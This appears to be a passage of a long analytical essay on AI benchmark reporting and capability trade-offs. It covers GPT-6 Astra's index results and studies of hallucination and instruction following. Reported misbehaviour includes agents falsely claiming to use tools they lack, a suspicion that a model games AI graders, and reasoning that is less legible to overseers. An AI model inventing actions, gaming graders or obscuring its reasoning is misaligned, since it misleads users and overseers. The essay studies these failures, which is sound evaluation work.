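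The order of events is partly in Anthropic's favor. According to Cherny, the company had already left MRCR out of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it announced the week before Opus 4.7 and released only to selected organizations. Anthropic therefore began dropping the test before the bad score became public, although it may already have known the score. It also included MRCR in the Opus 4.7 card, and outsiders might have taken much longer to notice the drop if it hadn't.

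GraphWalks is the only test in the long-context section of the system card for Opus 4.8, published on May 28. Opus 4.8 improved on GraphWalks, but the card doesn't show whether it recovered on MRCR, stayed near 32% on the longest conversations or fell further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Opus 5, from July, opens with gains in agentic coding, computer use, long professional tasks, mathematics and science. That list omits long-document retrieval, but the omission isn't evidence of a further decline.

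A lab can have good reasons to drop a test, such as when the leading models all score near the top or the questions have leaked into training data. But the reported results can be misleading if a bad score makes the lab more likely to drop a test. Suppose a lab reports ten tests, and each new model improves on eight and gets worse on two. If the lab replaces those two every time, readers see each decline in one release but never learn whether it lasted, and the tests that remain are the ones on which the lab's models have been improving.

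Outsiders can still run MRCR because OpenAI has published the questions. The independent site Context Arena does, and Anthropic took most of its rivals' scores from there. But cost is a barrier, since a single run of 100 prompts of a million tokens each would cost about $500 at Opus 4.7's price of $5 per million input tokens.

Anthropic dropped MRCR and kept only GraphWalks, whose million-token results outsiders can't reproduce. The longest GraphWalks prompts exceed the million tokens that Anthropic's public service accepts, so the company ran them with an internal setting. Some of the longest MRCR prompts also exceed the limit, but Opus 4.6's score on the ones that fit was within a percentage point of its score on the full set, so outsiders could largely reproduce the MRCR results.

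Anthropic handled method changes for BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA better. It reran older models so that readers could compare them fairly with Opus 4.8. It could have allowed a similar comparison here by reporting MRCR alongside GraphWalks for another two or three releases and explaining why it trusted MRCR less.

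## GPT-6 Astra, with gains and losses in one release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On MRCR, the test on which Claude Opus 4.7's score had dropped, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.3% for conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also improved on several tests of agentic coding, so a lab can improve both MRCR and agentic coding scores in the same release.

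Astra got worse at a few things, including producing professional documents. Reports disagreed about whether it was better overall. Its lead over Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index grew from 0.3 points to six within a week because the index changed.

### Results against GPT-5.6 Sol

Artificial Analysis (2026) published these results on September 9. Both models ran at their highest reasoning effort.

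| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks completed through a terminal | 40% | 59% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Objectives completed in business workflows, with no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule | 60% | 69% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | Questions about a body of code | 54% | 62% |
| GDP.pdf | Answers about long documents that meet every criterion | 27% | 31% |
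| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions answered correctly | – | 4 points higher |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 92% | 51% |
| AA-Briefcase | Overall Elo rating for long office projects | – | about 90 higher |
| AA-Briefcase, presentation | Elo rating for how professionally the work is presented | – | lower |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Elo rating for professional work in 44 occupations | – | about 45 lower |
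| DeepSWE | Software engineering tasks completed | 72% | 68% |

All three losses are on agentic tests. GPT-6 Astra improved on both non-agentic tests in the table, AA-Omniscience and GDP.pdf. If agentic competition were making models worse at everything else, we would expect more gains on the agentic tests and more losses on the others.

The DeepSWE loss may not be real. OpenAI's own results show a small gain on version 1.1 of the test, from 72.7% to 74.1%. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort level, while Artificial Analysis ran both models at maximum effort in Codex. A difference of a few points in either direction could come from these settings or from chance.

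OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra responds more safely than Sol to harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. However, Astra's written reasoning is less informative than Sol's to people overseeing the model. OpenAI says it is still investigating what this decline means for more capable models.

### What a hallucination rate of 92% means

A rate of 92% doesn't mean that Sol got 92% of the questions wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out to measure both what a model knows and whether it recognizes the gaps in its knowledge. Their test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A model can answer correctly, partly or wrongly, or decline to answer, and the hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers:

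hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Suppose Sol answers 50 of 100 questions correctly (an invented number, though the rates used here are real). Of the other 50, it gets 46 wrong and partly answers or declines four. Astra's accuracy is four points higher, so it answers 54 correctly. Of the other 46, it gets about 23 wrong and partly answers or declines the rest.

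In this example, Astra gives 23 fewer wrong answers but only four more correct ones, so most of the improvement comes from declining to answer more often instead of answering wrongly. That is still valuable to users, who might act on a wrong answer but can look up the right one if the model doesn't give one.

A model could also lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly, but that would tend to lower its accuracy, and Astra's accuracy rose.

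### From 45 Elo points to a win rate

GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, the OpenAI test on which GPT-5.2 had done well. In each of its 220 tasks, the model receives a request and any reference files, can search the web, run commands and look at images, and submits finished files, such as a report or a spreadsheet. An AI judge, drawn from a panel of three, compares two models' submissions for the same task without being told which models produced them.

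For two models whose ratings differ by a given gap, the expected win rate of the lower-rated one is

win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

With a gap of 45 points, Astra should win about 44% of its comparisons with Sol, counting a tie as half a win (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(45 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.44). Over 220 tasks, that is about 96 wins for Astra and 124 for Sol. If 14 of Sol's wins had gone to Astra, the two would have been equal.

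Chance could account for much of this. If two equally good models were compared once on each of the 220 tasks, each model's wins would typically differ from the expected 110 by about seven, so a shortfall of 14 would be unusual but not extraordinary. Artificial Analysis also uses comparisons with other models, which makes its ratings steadier. But each model attempts each task only once, so a few unlucky attempts affect all of that model's comparisons.

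The tables in OpenAI's announcement of Astra contain no GDPval score, although OpenAI had advertised GPT-5.2's result on that test. They do include Astra's Intelligence Index score, which was nearly unchanged.

### Did Astra stop too soon?

Astra took an average of 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. A turn is one message from the model, including any tool calls. The limit was 250 turns, so Astra was ending tasks as complete rather than running out of turns.

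Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as Sol, so OpenAI had good reason to make it use fewer tokens. In Artificial Analysis' tests of coding agents, Astra used a third as many tokens per task as Sol. If OpenAI rewarded short runs during training, Astra may have learned to skip checks that improve a document. For example, a model can turn a finished spreadsheet into an image to check for columns that are too narrow and then fix them, but this takes several turns. Skipping such checks would also explain the lower presentation rating on AA-Briefcase.

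But a model can make several tool calls in one turn, so fewer turns don't necessarily mean less work. Astra's efficiency also didn't make it worse in general. It used fewer tokens on coding tasks and still scored higher overall, and on AA-Briefcase the judges preferred its analysis to Sol's.

Another possible cause is that the AI judges score fuller reports higher, even when a busy manager would prefer shorter ones. OpenAI says it trained Astra to include only the context that matters in its documents, so its rating could fall without the work getting worse for the people who use it.

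An experiment could separate these explanations. Testers would let Astra finish each task normally and save a copy of its files. They would then tell it to open the files, check them against the request and correct any faults, until it had used about 45 turns. Judges would compare both versions with Sol's work. If Astra won 44% of comparisons with its first version and about half with the second, it had been stopping too soon. If the extra turns made no difference, the cause would have to be something else, such as the judges' taste or a loss of skill.

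The testers should also give Sol a limit of 24 turns. If its work became no better than Astra's first version, that would be further evidence that the number of turns matters. Each model would need several attempts at every task, since a difference of six percentage points is hard to detect with one. Human professionals should judge some of the pairs to check whether the AI judges favor longer work.

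Even a clear result wouldn't show why Astra stops early. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the same checkpoint and reward only one for short runs. If that copy used fewer tokens and produced worse documents, OpenAI would have found a trade-off between efficiency and quality. It wouldn't have shown that gains in agentic skill make a model worse at other things, because GDPval is itself an agentic test.

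### How the index changed the verdict

On the day of its release, Astra seemed barely an improvement. OpenAI's announcement listed a score of 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, compared with 60.9 for Sol. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* preserves the company's early summary, which described "similar performance" with fewer tokens but at a higher price. The next day, LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that independent evaluators had found no major advance.

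Also on September 4, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.2, on which Astra led Sol by four points. Version 4.3 followed within days and raised the lead to six. Astra's position among its rivals changed as well:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

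Every score fell because the new tests are harder. Astra's score fell the least, and Astra rose from fourth place in this group to a tie for first.

Most of Astra's six-point lead comes from particular tests. For tests scored in percentages, the effect on the index is the change in score multiplied by the test's weight. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis first subtracts 500 from the Elo rating and divides by 2,000, so a 90-point Elo difference counts as 4.5 percentage points. The table uses the same conversion for GDPval-AA, on the assumption that Artificial Analysis did too.

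| Part of version 4.3 | Change from Sol to Astra | Weight | Effect on index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination | 41 points better | 5% | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19 points better | 10% | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | about 90 Elo better | 15% | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | about 9 points better | 5% | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 4 points better | 10% | +0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 points better | 10% | +0.4 |
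| GDPval-AA v2 | about 45 Elo worse | 10% | −0.2 |

These effects add up to 5.7 points. The largest is from a test that isn't agentic, where Astra made up fewer answers. That added slightly more than completing more work in a terminal did.

Astra gained much less on the older index, only 0.3 points. Artificial Analysis had given GDPval-AA a 20% weight in that index, the highest of any test, and Astra's score on it fell by about 80 Elo points, according to early reports. By the same arithmetic, that drop lowered Astra's index score by about 0.8 points, while its gains on AA-Omniscience raised it by about 2. The other seven tests combined must therefore have lowered it by nearly a point.

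The revisions halved the weight of GDPval-AA and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, on both of which Astra had improved. They also removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the leading models all scored near the top. AutomationBench-AA then replaced a test of banking agents, and a harder version of Terminal-Bench replaced the old one.

The drop on GDPval-AA itself also shrank, from about 80 Elo points to about 45, which raised Astra's expected win rate against Sol from 39% to 44%. Artificial Analysis had improved how it chose which submissions to compare and had "re-anchored" the Elo scale. Re-anchoring shifts all ratings by the same amount without changing the gaps between them, so the new choice of comparisons more likely explains the change.

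Artificial Analysis says it had been planning the new index for months and held back updates to keep the old one stable during major launches. It also wanted more private tests. These are good reasons, and nothing suggests that it made the changes to help OpenAI. But choosing tests and weights still takes judgment, and a different reasonable choice would have produced a different lead.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra also led a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis use different scales, but Epoch AI's scores support the view that Astra was better overall than Sol.

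Anyone looking for trade-offs should therefore compare models on the same version of each individual test. An overall index can hide a loss if the test that shows it has a low weight or has been dropped. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from the index in October, though it still runs the test separately.

### The evidence on prose

Little is known about whether Astra writes better or worse than Sol. The closest measure is the presentation rating in AA-Briefcase, on which Sol still ranked first in September. AI judges pick the more professional-looking of two submissions, so the rating reflects layout as well as wording, and it covers only office work.

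Some early users thought Astra's writing had improved. In OpenAI's announcement, Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, calls Astra's testing reports "clearer and more concise". John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street says the model's messages are easier for developers to follow. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and neither man describes a blind comparison.

These opinions don't necessarily contradict the AA-Briefcase result. A short report can be easy for a programmer to read and still look sparse next to a longer one with charts. None of this evidence concerns essays, fiction or ordinary conversation. Surge AI's ratings by professional writers showed OpenAI's prose recovering after GPT-5.2, but they came out in August, before Astra.

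A ranking by one tester can't settle the matter either, even if the tester is a good judge of writing. Suppose someone compares two models on 20 prompts and prefers one 12 times. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. To detect a true preference of 55% with reasonable confidence, a tester would need at least several hundred comparisons. The prompts also have to cover the kinds of writing people want, and the tester mustn't know which model wrote which text.

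### GPT-6.2 Astra

In November, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* again emphasized professional work and efficiency, and OpenAI promised better results with fewer output tokens. The price per token fell by 20%.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the older model a score of 57 on version 5 of the index, the version in use by then. Only Claude Fable 5.2 ranked higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, both on the index and in factual accuracy, so OpenAI's continued focus on professional work had not left the new model weak on facts.

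Many users disliked it anyway. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes feedback as mostly negative and credits the model with "very high intelligence" but "very low wisdom". He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often does more than the task requires. OpenAI had praised the September model for the opposite qualities, saying it was better than earlier models at interpreting vague instructions and keeping track of the original request.

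If both descriptions are right, OpenAI's models got worse at understanding users in less than three months. But the descriptions come from different people with different interests, and neither is based on a test of both models. Mowshowitz's sources are also users who chose to comment.

Sam Altman partly agreed with the critics. In a post announcing the release, which Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in upcoming releases. He had made a similar promise about GPT-5.2's prose ten months earlier. This time he didn't say that the model had got worse or that OpenAI had neglected anything, so his remark is weaker evidence of a trade-off than the earlier one. It does show that OpenAI was willing to release a more capable model before it was satisfied with how pleasant the model was to work with.

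Mowshowitz also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will score highly, even when the user wanted something else. Three of the index's tests (AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf and FrontierCode 2.0) use AI judges to assess a model's work, and together they make up 35% of the index's weight. A model that had learned what these judges score highly could gain points without becoming more useful.

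It can't be the whole explanation for the model's high scores. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks in which programs check the results. It also leads AA-3D, in which people rate interactive 3D scenes, with 1318 Elo points to Fable 5.2's 1271. That gap implies that graders would prefer its work about 57% of the time. The graders judged what the model built, not what it was like to work with.

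## Experiments on hallucination and instruction following

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that could browse the web, run code and use other tools while working on an answer. It invented facts about people roughly twice as often as o1, an earlier reasoning model. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives results for both models, and for the smaller o4-mini, on PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, and SimpleQA, a set that covers many subjects.

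| Test | Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI wrote that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct ones and more false ones. The numbers fit this explanation. On SimpleQA, o3's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 100%, so both are apparently percentages of all the questions. If the same is true of PersonQA, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more false ones.

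OpenAI said it needed more research to find the cause. Willison noted that the company had apparently published no details of PersonQA, and he wasn't sure the result deserved the dozens of headlines it received.

Some later OpenAI models hallucinate less than their predecessors. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of SimpleQA questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer model thus gave about a third as many wrong answers, with slightly fewer right ones. GPT-6 Astra also made up far fewer answers than its predecessor, so hallucination has not consistently risen as OpenAI's models have become better agents.

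### Why right-or-wrong scoring favors guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in a research paper also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary scoring rules encourage models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a model with probability p of being right averages p points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining.

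Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for an error. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 0.75, the model loses three points for an error and should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

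For example, suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 60% chance on 30 and a 10% chance on the other 30. These are its average results:

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 57 | 43 | 57 | 14 | −72 |
| The 70 with at least a 60% chance | 54 | 16 | 54 | 38 | 6 |
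| The 40 with a 90% chance | 36 | 4 | 36 | 32 | 24 |

With no penalty for errors, the model scores best by answering every question, even though the last 30 answers add only three correct ones and 27 errors. With a three-point penalty, it scores best by answering only the questions it is surest about.

Training with verifiable rewards can directly teach a model to guess. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, says "I don't know" six times, guesses wrongly once and guesses correctly once. Only the correct guess earns a reward, so the formula in the *GLM-5* report gives it an advantage of about +2.65 and gives each of the other seven attempts about −0.38. The training therefore discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a false answer. If no guess is correct, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, so abstaining never earns a positive advantage.

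Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One is SWE-bench, on which an agent that admits it couldn't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken repair. But most of the others, such as Humanity's Last Exam, aren't agentic. The incentive to guess comes from right-or-wrong scoring, so it would exist even if labs competed only on exams.

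Some hallucination also starts before post-training. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Post-training can then teach it to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, or to guess.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers tested how scoring affects whether a remedy for hallucination looks like an improvement. They gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it kept the first; otherwise, it abstained. All four models made fewer errors, but they also gave fewer correct answers, because they sometimes discarded a correct answer when the other one disagreed.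 A lab that looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the remedy.

The argument shows that labs have an incentive to train models to guess, but not how strongly they respond to it. Most of the authors worked at OpenAI, and they put much of the blame on field-wide scoreboards. The results for GPT-5-thinking-mini suggest that a lab can still reward abstention if it accepts a slightly lower score.

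### Agents that invent tools

Training experiments can show more directly whether agent training makes a model less reliable. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied models that claim to use tools they don't have. Their benchmark covers 296 tools and has two tests. In the no-tool test, the user asks the model to use a particular tool, but the model has no tools at all. In the distractor test, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should say that it can't do what the user wants.

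One model was asked to look up a restaurant with a tool it didn't have. It claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". The researchers used another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, to judge the answers and checked some of its judgments by hand.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on artificial tasks that required it to combine several tools, and rewarded it based on the outcome. As the model got better at these tasks, it also invented or misused tools more often in both tests. They then trained another copy with the same data, reward and settings, but didn't require it to reason before using a tool.

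| Model | Hallucinated, no-tool test | Hallucinated, distractor test | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

This trade-off is interference, because the researchers changed nothing else that might have made the model less honest. On a separate test of tool use, the copy trained with reasoning improved from 13.6% to 23.5%, so it was a better agent when it had the right tools. It followed instructions almost as well as before, falling from 62.4% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 60.8% to 59.4% on a harder test.

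Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning, rather than reinforcement learning in general, is most closely associated with the rise in hallucination. But the two trained copies also learned different amounts, since the reward rose by 0.23 with reasoning and 0.06 without it. A model that has learned more about using tools may be more likely to try to use them. The researchers saved checkpoints every 100 steps, so they could compare the two copies at the same reward. If the reasoning copy already invented many more tools when its reward was 0.28, reasoning would be the more likely cause.

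The choice of training tasks probably mattered too. Every task came with the tools needed to solve it, so training never included a case where the right response was to say that the model couldn't help. Yin and colleagues also trained a copy without tools on school mathematics problems, all of which had answers, and it too began to invent tools more often. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also treats the result as a failure to learn when to abstain.

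Rewarding only the final answer can also make a model use real tools more than it needs to. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), the average number of turns in which a 7-billion-parameter model called a tool rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training, which was more than the researchers estimated the problems could reasonably require.

To look for an explanation, Yin and colleagues compared each model's internal activity before and after training, using a measure on which 1 means no change. After the mathematics training, the measure stayed above 0.9 on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 on tool requests in the early and middle layers. This suggests that the training disturbed how the model handled tools. But after training on tool tasks, activity changed by about the same amount for mathematics and tools, so a disturbance specific to tools can't be the whole explanation.

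### What the remedies cost

Yin and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the model they had trained with reasoning:

| Remedy | Hallucinated, no-tool test | Hallucinated, distractor test | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| An instruction to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Direct preference optimization | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In this experiment, some pairs favored admitting that a tool was missing, and others favored using an available tool so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. This training reversed a little over 60% of the rise in hallucination but also erased almost half of the gain on tool tasks.

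Yin and colleagues say that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but they tested only two remedies on one small model, which is too little evidence for that claim. They acknowledge that they didn't try changing the reward, which would be the obvious remedy if the problem is that abstaining is never rewarded.

They also tested larger models, comparing ordinary versions with versions trained for reasoning:

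| Model | Parameters | No-tool test, ordinary → reasoning | Distractor test, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 671 billion | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

All three pairs show an increase, but it is far smaller than in the 7-billion-parameter experiment. For Kimi K2, the no-tool rates correspond to about 3 and 13 of the 296 requests. The models are also finished products, so the two versions in each pair may differ in more than reasoning. These results make it plausible that the problem exists in large models, but the size of the effect in the small model is a poor guide to how serious it is in large ones.

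### Mathematics problems with extra instructions

In *The Reasoning Trap*, training barely affected instruction following. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, found a larger decline using MathIF, a test that combines mathematics problems with instructions about the answer. For example, a model might have to solve a problem without using commas, include the word "condition" and end with a particular sentence. A program checks whether the answer follows these instructions.

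MathIF has 420 problems, ranging from primary school to international competition level. A third have one instruction, a third have two and a third have three. The stricter of its two scores counts a problem as passed only if the model follows every instruction, whether or not it solves the mathematics. The other score is the share of instructions followed, so a model that follows two out of three gets 67% instead of zero.

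The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on only 50.7% of the problems. That low score doesn't show that reasoning training made the model less obedient, since it could have been just as bad before. Fu and colleagues therefore trained several small models themselves. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Followed every instruction | Average accuracy in mathematics |
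|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The worked solutions were long chains of reasoning from a stronger model. Before learning to imitate them, Qwen2.5-7B followed every instruction on 67 problems. Afterwards it did so on 33, and reinforcement learning then lowered the count to 32. Reinforcement learning alone did less damage than imitation, so the verifiable reward was not the main cause of the loss.

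The format reward gave the model a small bonus for marking where its reasoning began and ended. With this bonus, the model kept most of its ability to follow instructions but improved less at mathematics. Fu and colleagues suspect the markers helped because models follow instructions better when they separate their reasoning from the answer, but they don't establish this.

The results for the other three models are less convincing. Before training, they followed every instruction on only 9% to 10% of the problems, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning lowered this by one or two percentage points, which could be chance. All the training used mathematics problems, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a lab included some training on following instructions, as a lab building a commercial product probably would.

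Fu and colleagues suggest that a model loses track of an instruction during long reasoning. To test this, they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed every instruction on 59.3% of the problems, up from 43.8%, but it solved 63.8% of them, down from 70.0%. The model evidently could have followed many of the instructions it had ignored. Developers can therefore recover some of the lost instruction following without retraining the model, if they accept lower accuracy.

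### The dispute over training pipelines

Some evidence suggests that reasoning training can make models more accurate about facts. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared released reasoning models with versions that don't reason. Their results depended on whether developers had trained the reasoning models with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The table shows the percentage of questions that some of these models answered correctly, first without reasoning and then with it. TriviaQA is an easier set of factual questions than SimpleQA.

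| Training for reasoning | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
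| Fine-tuning only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models that received both kinds of training improved on both tests. Yao and colleagues conclude that a full training pipeline generally reduces hallucination, while partial pipelines increase it. Leading labs generally use both kinds of training, so the worst results may not apply to their products.

However, these scores measure accuracy, not how often models hallucinate. On PersonQA, o3 was 12 points more accurate than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. Accuracy can also fall without a model stating anything false. For example, some models trained only with reinforcement learning got stuck repeating themselves and never gave an answer.

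Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each question ten times and treated the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. If a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, but such answers are right only 60% of the time, it is overconfident by 30 points. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 14.6 to 12 points in GLM-Z1-32B, which was trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It rose by about 4 points in a model trained only with reinforcement learning, and by about 1.5 and 7 points in two models trained only with fine-tuning. These results support their conclusion better than the accuracy results do, but they cover only four reasoning models.

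Finally, they tested for signs of uncertainty in the models' internal activity. For four of the five models, the published results are identical to the TriviaQA accuracy scores. This looks like a copying error, so the test adds little evidence.

DeepSeek-R1 helps explain how the two groups of researchers reached such different conclusions. It answered more factual questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3 in Yao and colleagues' tests, but it invented tools more often in Yin and colleagues' tests, which a full training pipeline evidently didn't prevent. Both results can be true because reasoning can help a model recall facts from its training and also make it more likely to invent something when it should stop.

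Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train any models, so other differences between the releases could explain their results. In their survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) treat the question as unsettled. They cite Li and Ng, who found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after fine-tuning.

### Reasoning switched on and off

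Newer studies of larger models also give mixed results. *HalluWorld* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning lowered Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions that a model could answer by reading the supplied material carefully, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions that required working out what would happen next. Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent plausible steps.

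*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that on TriviaQA, reasoning corrected some of the Qwen3 models' wrong answers but also led them to drop some correct ones.

In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, reasoning models hallucinated more than other models overall. They were more likely to abstain when asked directly whether something existed, but did much worse when asked what it meant, or for a date or place connected with it. Questions that assume the thing exists seem to lead them to accept that it does. But more reasoning didn't always increase hallucination. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low, although at medium and high effort it often ran out of space before finishing.

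The Claude comparison is especially useful because it involves leading commercial models, but it tests the effect of turning reasoning on, not the effect of training. A user who gets more invented steps with reasoning on can turn it off. The comparison doesn't show whether training Opus 4.6 to reason or act as an agent also made its answers worse with reasoning off. To find that out, researchers would have to repeat Yin and colleagues' controlled training on a much larger model.

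### Rewarding "I don't know"

*REIN* (2026), by researchers at Zhejiang and Fudan universities, tested a remedy that *The Reasoning Trap* left out. During training, the model makes several attempts at each question. If none of them is right, training rewards it for saying "I don't know". In ordinary training with verifiable rewards, the model learns nothing from such questions, because every attempt earns zero. The method also trains the model to review its reasoning before it answers.

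This reduced the researchers' measure of hallucination by 58% to 72%, depending on the model. The models still attempted 86% to 91% of the questions on average, and their accuracy on those rose by 6.6% to 14.2%. Declining roughly one question in ten is a disadvantage on a test that gives no credit for abstaining, but many users would accept it to get far fewer false answers.

*REIN* tested models on questions rather than tool use, so its results don't directly contradict Yin and colleagues' finding that increasing reliability reduces utility. A lab could try the same idea with agents by removing a necessary tool from some training tasks and rewarding the model for reporting that it can't finish them. The lab could then check whether the model had become too cautious by seeing how often it gives up on the tasks that still have all their tools.

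## Experiments on agent training and refusal of harmful requests

In *The Reasoning Trap*, every training task came with the tools needed to finish it, so the model never learned when to stop. Agents also train mostly on harmless tasks, and may never practice refusing a request. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such training makes models more willing to carry out harmful requests. It often did, but experiments with other kinds of training have given different results.

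### Training on harmless tasks

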